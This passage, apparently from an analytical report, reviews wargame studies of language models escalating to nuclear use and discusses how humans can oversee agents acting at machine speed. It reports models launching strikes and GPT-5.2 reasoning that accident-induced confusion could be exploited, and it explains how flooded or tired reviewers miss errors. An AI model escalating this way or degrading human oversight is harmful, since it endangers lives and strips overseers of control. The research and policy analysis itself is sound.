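Several scenarios also pushed the models towards escalation. In one, the models read that failure to strike first meant certain destruction and that success required nuclear action. In another, they read that there was a taboo on nuclear weapons, but that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Both scenarios had deadlines, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

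The reversal also rests on very few games. By Fisher's exact test, a change at least as large as Claude's would occur about 6 per cent of the time if deadlines made no difference, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two results are not independent, because much of both reversals comes from the same six games, in which Claude beat GPT-5.2 three times without a deadline and lost to it three times with one.

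The best-known figure, 95 per cent, should also be read with care. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling in its title, but Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of 21. He counts any action at or above the step for a limited strike as use, although two of the higher steps, including the threat against cities, are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat without the full effects of nuclear war, so the share of games in which someone actually used a weapon may be somewhat lower.

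Payne also concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone, because opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. To show that the threats had no effect, he would need to compare that rate with the rate after conventional moves.

The rules alone can't explain the results, since the models behaved differently under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond talk of nuclear weapons, while two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns. Claude also never chose all-out nuclear war, although that would have gained it the most territory.

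### GPT-5.2 in three different tests

Touchent (2026) also tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes how nine models were each asked for a single move on the last turn of a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against one that had none and couldn't retaliate. Under the rules, a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons.

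The table shows how often five of the models launched when the prompt was in English, with 30 runs for each figure.

| Model | When losing | When level | When already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These Claude models are newer than Payne's, and some of them held back even though launching carried no risk. The language they reasoned in also mattered. When Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs if Touchent told it to write its analysis in English. This fell to 37 per cent if it was told to reason in Japanese, with the prompt still in English. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and human lives, neither of which was in the prompt. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent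 of runs in every language tested.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found the same GPT-5.2 far more restrained. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by specialists in international relations, and asked them to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

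Neither test included an opponent who responded, so neither replaces Payne's games. But GPT-5.2 almost always launched when the rules let it win without penalty by doing so, almost never recommended launching in realistic crises, and changed its behaviour with the scenario in Payne's games. A single escalation rate for the model would therefore mean little.

The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crises. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wants support for a nuclear threat may therefore be able to get it just by asking again. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised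 the United States (10 per cent). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

### Deadlines, messages and goals

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler game than Payne's and isolated the effect of a known ending better. Each round, two agents chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing. Chupilkin ran 20 games of each version with each of four models.

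| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents that don't know how many rounds there will be | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents that know there will be exactly 10 rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send each other messages | 42.5% |

Every version had a maximum of 10 rounds, so the third changed only what the agents knew about that limit. The result fits the theory that cooperation breaks down when players know which round is the last. A deadline can therefore cause escalation even without an alarming story.

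The messages prevented many wars, even though they were not binding and an agent could promise peace and then attack. In Payne's games, each side's signal reached the other only after both had moved, so the models couldn't use it to agree to pause on that turn. A channel for negotiation might have made those games more peaceful too.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

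League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the goals may cause more of the escalation than the models do. They ran each version only a few times and can't tell whether the first two versions stayed peaceful because the agents had no goals or because they could choose their moves freely. If the goals matter more, that isn't very reassuring, because a state that delegates a crisis to an agent will usually give it a goal.

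Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few authors have explained how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in training data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't by itself account for the differences between models that were probably trained on much of the same material.

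### Would people do any better?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues used human players. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that leaders are more restrained than Payne's models. But Payne notes that this record covers only about 80 years, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons may never have faced enough pressure to break.

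In the most direct comparison of language models with national-security experts, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave both the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. The same year, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a simulation. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Both studies used models several generations older than today's.

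The newer studies also leave out the most recent models. Payne tested a version of Claude from May 2025, and neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues tested anything newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro and its contemporaries. The most recent models could be more cautious or better at winning such games, but these results don't show which.

### From an accident to a war

Agents may also start a war that neither side wants. In Payne's tournament, 86 per cent of games had at least one accident, even though each nuclear-level action had at most a 15 per cent chance of causing one. Small risks add up when agents act often. At 10 per cent per action, the chance of at least one accident in 20 actions is 88 per cent. At one in a thousand, an agent that took 36 actions a day would still have a 66 per cent chance of an accident within a month.

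An accident is dangerous because the other side may take it for an attack. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is planning to attack. A hostile rival would make a sudden large move half the time, and a peaceful one would make the same move by accident 5 per cent of the time. If the state sees such a move, the chance that its rival is hostile rises to about 53 per cent. The rival could say that the move was an accident, but a hostile rival would say the same. Pulling troops back would be more convincing, but it takes time and gives up an advantage.

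Payne's models sometimes tried to exploit the confusion that accidents caused. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this could be useful. In another case, it ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

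Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two were accidents of this kind, both by GPT-5.2, and in the third Gemini chose it deliberately. A forum post took its title from this count, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, but three cases are too few to establish a ratio, and Payne chose how often accidents happened and how far they could escalate an action. Both accidents also escalated nuclear actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen itself.

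Fast retaliation can turn a small incident into a war before anyone can stop it. Suppose two states order their agents to answer every hostile act within a minute, one step higher on an escalation ladder like Payne's. After a border incident near the bottom of the ladder, the agents would climb 20 steps in 20 minutes. If the two leaders need half an hour to find out what happened and speak to each other, they will agree to stop too late. If each agent had to wait six hours before replying, the leaders could talk before the first response. As with the booksellers' programs, the danger comes from the combination of the two sides' rules.

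*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which people directed imagined autonomous forces in a future conflict. The speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at recognising signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The exercise was exploratory and used no working AI agents, and today's language models can read a diplomatic message much better than the systems of 2020 could. But an agent that understands an offer to stop also needs the authority and enough time to accept it.

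### Why a state might automate a threat

A state might still want an automatic response that its leaders can't stop, because a threat works better if the other side believes they can't back out. Strategic delegation in business relies on the same reasoning.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if its victim doesn't retaliate and loses 100 if it does. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 9 per cent. The attacker therefore attacks if it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the victim's leader would start a nuclear war in response, but not if it believes that a machine will retaliate 90 per cent of the time. But false alarms could also set off the machine. If the probability of that is 1 per cent a year, the chance of an accidental war over 30 years is 26 per cent.

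In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could activate it during a crisis. If the system then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered removing the officers but decided against it.

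The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred an enemy, but automating retaliation may have given Soviet leaders more time to decide. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die can wait when a warning looks doubtful, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance.

If a state does announce its system, the threat seems to become more believable. In survey experiments that Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz published in 2025, British MPs and members of the public considered a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia. Nuclear threats could seem more credible when an automated system would carry them out, because people had less control over the launch. The case was hypothetical, however, and a government in a real crisis would also have to judge whether the system existed and whether its owner could secretly turn it off.

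Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, though models already advise military planners.

A language model would also be a strange choice for such a system. An automatic threat is credible because the enemy can predict the response, and most of the models Jensen and colleagues tested didn't give consistent answers to the same crisis. A simple fixed rule would bind a state much more firmly, though it would be just as likely to trigger a response to a false alarm.

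## How much can a human check when agents act at machine speed?

A firm or government that keeps a human in the loop expects that person to stop the agent's bad decisions. The person has to notice that an action is waiting, understand it, decide, and respond before the opponent's next move makes the answer useless. Agents often leave too little time for that, or produce more actions than anyone can read. Even reviewers with enough time tend to approve what a usually reliable machine proposes.

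### The time budget

Suppose a supervisor takes two minutes to answer an alert: 20 seconds to notice it, 60 to understand it, 30 to decide and 10 to send the answer. That is fast enough to approve a response to a rival who changes prices every ten minutes. But a missile that comes over a ship's horizon 27 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, reaches the ship in 90 seconds, before the supervisor can answer.

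| Contest | Time available | What a person can realistically approve |
|---|---|---|
| Share trading | 5 to 10 microseconds in a typical race | A program's limits, but no single order in the race |
| Missile defence | About a minute at short range, up to half an hour for intercontinental missiles | Sometimes a single launch |
| Network defence | Under a second per request, often hours for a whole intrusion | Disconnecting a machine, but not every blocked request |
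| Online pricing | Minutes to a day | Single price changes, if there are few products |
| Diplomacy | Hours to weeks | Every message |

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light. That is 25,000 times as long as a lead of 10 microseconds, so no amount of training would let a human compete in the trading race. Humans have more time in network defence. An attacking agent may send several requests a second, but the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range took even the faster model about 15 hours. A defender who can't judge each request may still have several hours to decide whether to disconnect a server.

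Missing the deadline also matters more in some contests than in others. A shop loses some sales if it responds to a price cut an hour late, but a ship may sink if its response to a missile is delayed by a minute. Diplomacy leaves plenty of time for checking, but only as long as people write the messages on both sides.

Jamming can also prevent a human from controlling a drone in time. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most of today's military drones depend on a continuous link to an operator. If the enemy cuts that link, the operator's decision never arrives, no matter how quickly it is made. An army that wants its drones to keep working under jamming therefore has a reason to automate them that has little to do with speed.

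### More actions than reviewers

Even a slow contest can overwhelm the reviewers if there are enough actions. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents that each take six consequential actions an hour, and a person needs two minutes to review each action. An hour of activity then creates 12,000 minutes of work, so the firm needs 200 people reviewing at any moment. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the firm has to employ 840 reviewers. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the calculations that follow.

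Actions also arrive unevenly, so some of them have to wait. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and random review times, the average time from request to answer is

t / (1 − u),

where t is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With 24 actions an hour at two minutes each, u is 0.8 and an answer takes 10 minutes on average. With 28.5 actions an hour, u is 0.95 and an answer takes 40 minutes. Large teams have shorter queues because whoever is free can take the next case. But any team that has to answer quickly must have spare reviewers, who will look like a waste of money on most days.

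### What one review is worth

If delay is expensive, a review may cost more than it saves. A simple formula for its value is

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − k·t.

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. The reviewer vetoes a good action with probability f, in which case the principal loses the benefit B. The principal also loses k for each minute of delay, and the review takes t minutes.

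Suppose 2 per cent of actions are mistakes, the reviewer catches half of them, and each catch saves $1,000. The reviewer also wrongly vetoes 5 per cent of good actions, each worth $20. Reviewing an action then saves $10 on average and loses about $1 in vetoed good actions. If the review takes two minutes and each minute of delay costs $3, the firm gains about $3 per action. If each minute costs $6, it loses about $3. Review breaks even when delay costs about $4.50 a minute, not counting the reviewer's pay.

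When a rival gets faster, delay does more harm, so a check that was worthwhile can become wasteful even though the agent makes just as many mistakes. A rival can also change the other numbers on purpose. It could flood the reviewer with harmless cases to lower d, then make a move likely to provoke a mistake.

In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must also sign an explanation. The memo covers getting equipment to troops, not individual decisions to fire, but it makes refusing a request more work than approving one.

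### Why reviewers miss errors

The value of a review depends heavily on d, and people often overestimate it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without one. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, about 65 per cent followed the aid.

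Knowing a little about AI may not make people much better at judging its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore move some reviewers from distrusting AI to relying on it too much.

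Newer evidence comes from people who supervise software agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue".

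Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent, according to an account of Anthropic's results on the software blog Hyrax. An automatic classifier, which sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers' block rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests.

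With d at 13.6 per cent instead of the 50 per cent used earlier, a review is worth its delay only if each minute of delay costs less than about 87 cents. With d at 5 per cent, a review saves $1 but loses 98 cents by vetoing good actions, so it is worth almost nothing even if the delay costs nothing. A tired reviewer who approves nearly everything will also veto fewer good actions, so the true value is probably a little higher.

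Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, since it sells the agent and built the classifier. The dangerous commands in a test may also be easier or harder to recognise than those in ordinary work. The classifier still let 116 commands through. A rival who found one command that fooled it could use the same trick against every customer, whereas human reviewers would not all make the same mistake at once.

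Users do read some requests carefully. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. A plan describes the whole job, so a person can compare it with what they wanted, while a single command may mean little by itself. Users also review a plan only once per job, while requests to approve commands come dozens of times an hour.

### The Patriot shootdowns

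The Patriot, an American air-defence system, caused two fatal errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq even though soldiers were supervising it. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their battery had no link to the wider command network, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

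The next day another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar, believing it was the enemy's. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody ordered the launch. An officer told the crew to make the launchers ready, apparently as a precaution, but the system was in automatic firing mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

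In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion of Iraq. It noted that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. Automatic operation made sense for heavy missile attacks, in which people couldn't have judged each target, but Iraq fired few missiles. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were 60 Patriot units, so the radars detected friendly aircraft perhaps millions of times. Even a tiny error rate was likely to produce a tragedy. The board recommended giving operators more control.

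The soldiers met the definition of a human in or on the loop, but they had no independent way to tell that the software was wrong. On 2 April they apparently did not realise what their order would set off.

### Human approval in recent wars

In Gaza the dispute is about how carefully people checked targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't compare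 either account with the army's records.

If the officer's account is right, the problem was mainly volume. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than six years of full-time work at 20 minutes each. An army may have only a short time to strike someone whose location it has just learned, but it can usually check in advance whether that person is a militant, so no opponent's next move forced anyone to make that check in 20 seconds.

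In Ukraine, people still do much of the work in drone strikes. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A typical strike by one small drone with a live video feed needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything on its own and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it says that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

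Part of that contradiction may be a matter of definition. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, complains that people use "autonomous weapons" for several different things. One drone may keep flying towards a tank its pilot chose before the enemy jammed the signal. Another may search a forest for anything that looks like a tank. Both attack without a working link to a human, but they are very different because a human chose the first drone's target.

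The United States used AI tools, including Anthropic's, in its 2026 operations against Iran. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person starting each action. For the future it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

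A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine describes a possible future. Neither covers how much time the person has or what they see besides the system's recommendation.

AI could also help people catch errors. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public sources such as online maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. The reviewer would then see fewer cases and have a specific reason to doubt each one. The revision came out a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian primary school that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg doesn't report that AI played any part in that strike.

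The number of systems to supervise will probably grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to start operating a new headquarters for its scattered drone efforts by October 2027. Agents that plan and decide are further off. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) cautioned in April that many uses of such agents outside the laboratory were still experimental.

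### Errors that people caught

People have stopped some very dangerous errors. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a test scenario into the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and within minutes they concluded the alarm was false.

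On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to respond.

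Unlike the soldiers who shot down the Tornado, these officers had several minutes and could compare the alarm with another source. Petrov also knew what he expected a real attack to look like. Alarms about nuclear war were rare, so the officers weren't reviewing dozens of them a day. A principal who wants useful review can try to reproduce these conditions, but we can't tell from two famous successes how often other people would have failed under them.

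### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define what is appropriate or require a person to approve each use of force. It also doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon published this version.

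Its definitions depend on who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. The drone that follows a chosen tank after losing its signal is therefore semi-autonomous, while the drone that searches the forest for tanks is autonomous.

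The main safeguards come before anyone uses an autonomous weapon. It must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else break off or request further instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons reach the troops.

Several kinds of system are exempt from this senior review. One is human-supervised defences that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as the defences fire at objects and not people. Such attacks leave a human the least time to check anything. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. It is hard to judge how strict the process is, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not discuss the review of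 any particular weapon.

The directive excludes cyber weapons, so an agent that attacks computer networks needs no approval under it. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which could leave out software that only recommends targets. CSIS argues that such software can do what the definition describes and that the directive should cover it explicitly. A proposal in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that recommends targets or influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

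These rules date from January 2023 and may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline and asked in a letter how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops, as Patriot did in 2003.

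### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to civilian systems. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

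For most high-risk systems, this does not mean that a person approves each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each reviewer caught 13.6 per cent of errors, as in Anthropic's test, and they worked independently, two would together catch only about 25 per cent, and fewer if the second tended to trust the first.

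Article 14 names automation bias and requires designs that help supervisors stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since most of the students in the flight simulator followed the wrong advice even with accurate gauges in front of them. A provider could meet the requirement more convincingly by measuring how many planted errors its customers' supervisors catch.

The article does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the AI Act excludes them. The Act's duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. The list of high-risk uses includes AI meant to influence how people vote, but generally not agents that set shop prices, haggle over used furniture or trade shares.

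### Alternatives to approving each action

A principal who can't have every action checked has other ways to keep control. The staff numbers in the table are for the same illustrative firm, where agents take 6,000 actions an hour and each review takes two minutes.

| Method | Reviewers at any moment | What it is good at | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 200 | Single errors, if reviewers notice them | Much of what tired reviewers see |
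| Approve the riskiest 5% | 10 | Single errors with large consequences | Risky actions that look ordinary |
| Check a random sample afterwards | 1 | Faults that keep recurring | A single disaster |
| Set limits beforehand | None | Anything above a fixed size or outside a fixed area | Harm within the limits |
| Stop the agents | Someone on watch | Harm that is still going on | Harm already done |

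Reviewing only the riskiest actions can be worthwhile even when reviewing every action is not. In the earlier example, where each minute of delay costs $6, reviewing everything loses about $3 per action. Suppose a mistake would cost $10,000 in 5 per cent of the actions and about $526 in the rest, which keeps the average at $1,000. Reviewing one of the risky actions is then worth about $87, while reviewing one of the others loses about $8. This only works if someone can tell beforehand which actions are risky.

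People already check agents more closely when more is at stake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions of Claude Code at once and looks in on them when needed, but checks each action when the work affects other teams. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports a similar rule from September 2026. All AI-generated code at the Pentagon must pass review and testing, and a person must approve any change to functions critical for security or safety.

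Sampling needs few people but takes time. One reviewer can check 30 of the 6,000 actions the firm's agents take each hour. If 2 per cent of all actions are wrong and the reviewer recognises half of the errors they check, the chance of finding at least one is 26 per cent after an hour and 91 per cent after eight. By then the agents have made about 960 mistakes. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are prices set slightly too low. But if one of that day's 48,000 actions is catastrophic, the reviewer has about a one in 400 chance of finding it, and only after it has happened.

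Limits set beforehand work at machine speed because a program can enforce them. A limit has to be connected to the system it restrains, and Knight Capital's was not. A principal can work out how tight the limit has to be from how quickly its staff can react and how much it can afford to lose. If staff need 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, and the firm can afford to lose $10,000, the agent should not be able to lose more than $500 a minute.

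Limits also have weaknesses in a contest. A rival who discovers that an agent can never offer more than $500 will offer $501. Limits can't cover situations that nobody foresaw, and many small actions may add up to something harmful even if each is allowed. The Amazon booksellers could have capped their prices, but a cap of $200 would still have let both programs charge far more than anyone would pay.

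A stop command is useful only if it works and someone can give it quickly. Knight lost about $10 million for every minute it took to regain control. It also matters who has the power to stop a system. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier's ability to cut off a system could be dangerous in a battle, but removing it leaves one fewer party able to intervene if the government's own supervisors fail to.

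Stopping can also do harm. A trading program halted after buying shares but before selling the contracts meant to offset them leaves its owner exposed to price changes, and a missile-defence battery that shuts down during an attack leaves people undefended. The designer of such a system has to decide in advance how it can stop safely, such as by selling off positions gradually or returning control of each launch to the crew. The crew will then have to take over the machine's decisions at short notice, possibly with little recent practice.

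## Does competition push humans out of decisions?

Human review takes time, and as rivals get faster, the delay can start to do more harm than the review prevents. Many people therefore expect competing firms and states to drop human review to avoid losing to faster rivals, even though each side would prefer a contest in which people still check the agents.

### A game about dropping review

Suppose two equal rivals, A and B, each decide whether people will review their agent's actions. If both keep review, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one drops it, that side is faster and gets 8, while the other gets 2. If both drop it, neither is faster and each gets 5. But unreviewed agents also make mistakes that a person would have caught. Accidents caused by each unreviewed agent reduce its own side's expected payoff by *a* and the other side's by *x*.

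A side gains 3 by dropping review, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if the rival keeps review, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival has dropped it. A side therefore does better by dropping review whenever *a* is below 3. The size of *x* doesn't affect the decision, because neither side can prevent the accidents that the other's agent causes. With *a* = 1 and *x* = 3, the results are as follows, with A's first.

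| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| **A drops review** | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

Both sides drop review and end with 1 instead of 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the owners' choice of aggressive instructions.

The trap exists because acting faster in this game only moves gains from one side to the other. If each side also saved 5 by no longer paying reviewers, both would end with 6 and have no reason to bring the reviewers back. Competitors can remove people from a decision because human review costs more than it is worth, and that isn't a failure of competition.

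If each side has to pay for all the harm it causes, dropping review costs it 1 + 3 = 4, which is more than the 3 it gains, so both keep review. If victims recover only a share *s* of their losses, dropping review costs 1 + 3*s*, so both keep review only when *s* is above two thirds. A victim who can't show whose agent did the damage recovers nothing.

Courts can at least make firms pay for harm. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says AI companies should be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. When judges assess reasonable care, they often look at what other firms do, so once a whole industry has dropped human review, a firm without it may no longer seem careless.

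No court can reliably make a rival state pay compensation. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States didn't agree to compensate the Iranian victims' families until 1996, and did so without admitting legal liability. A government that expects to pay little, years later, or nothing at all will count *a* and mostly ignore *x*.

Rivals who meet repeatedly might keep human review without a court to enforce it. By the same formula as for high prices, each side keeps review if it gives the next round a weight of at least (7 − 5)/(7 − 1), or one third, and expects the other to drop review for good in response. Each side must therefore be able to notice when the other stops reviewing. This is harder than noticing a price cut, because prices are public and approvals happen inside a firm or a ministry. A rival's speed may reveal the change,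 since a person can't read and approve an offer in half a second.

Trust becomes more useful if the numbers change slightly. Suppose the faster side gains only 2, the slower side still loses 3, and *a* is 2.5. Each side now does better to keep human review if it expects its rival to keep it, and to drop it if it expects its rival to drop it. Both sides keeping review is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both sides dropping it, so believable assurances could be enough to preserve human review.

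### Races between developers

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precautions, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins.

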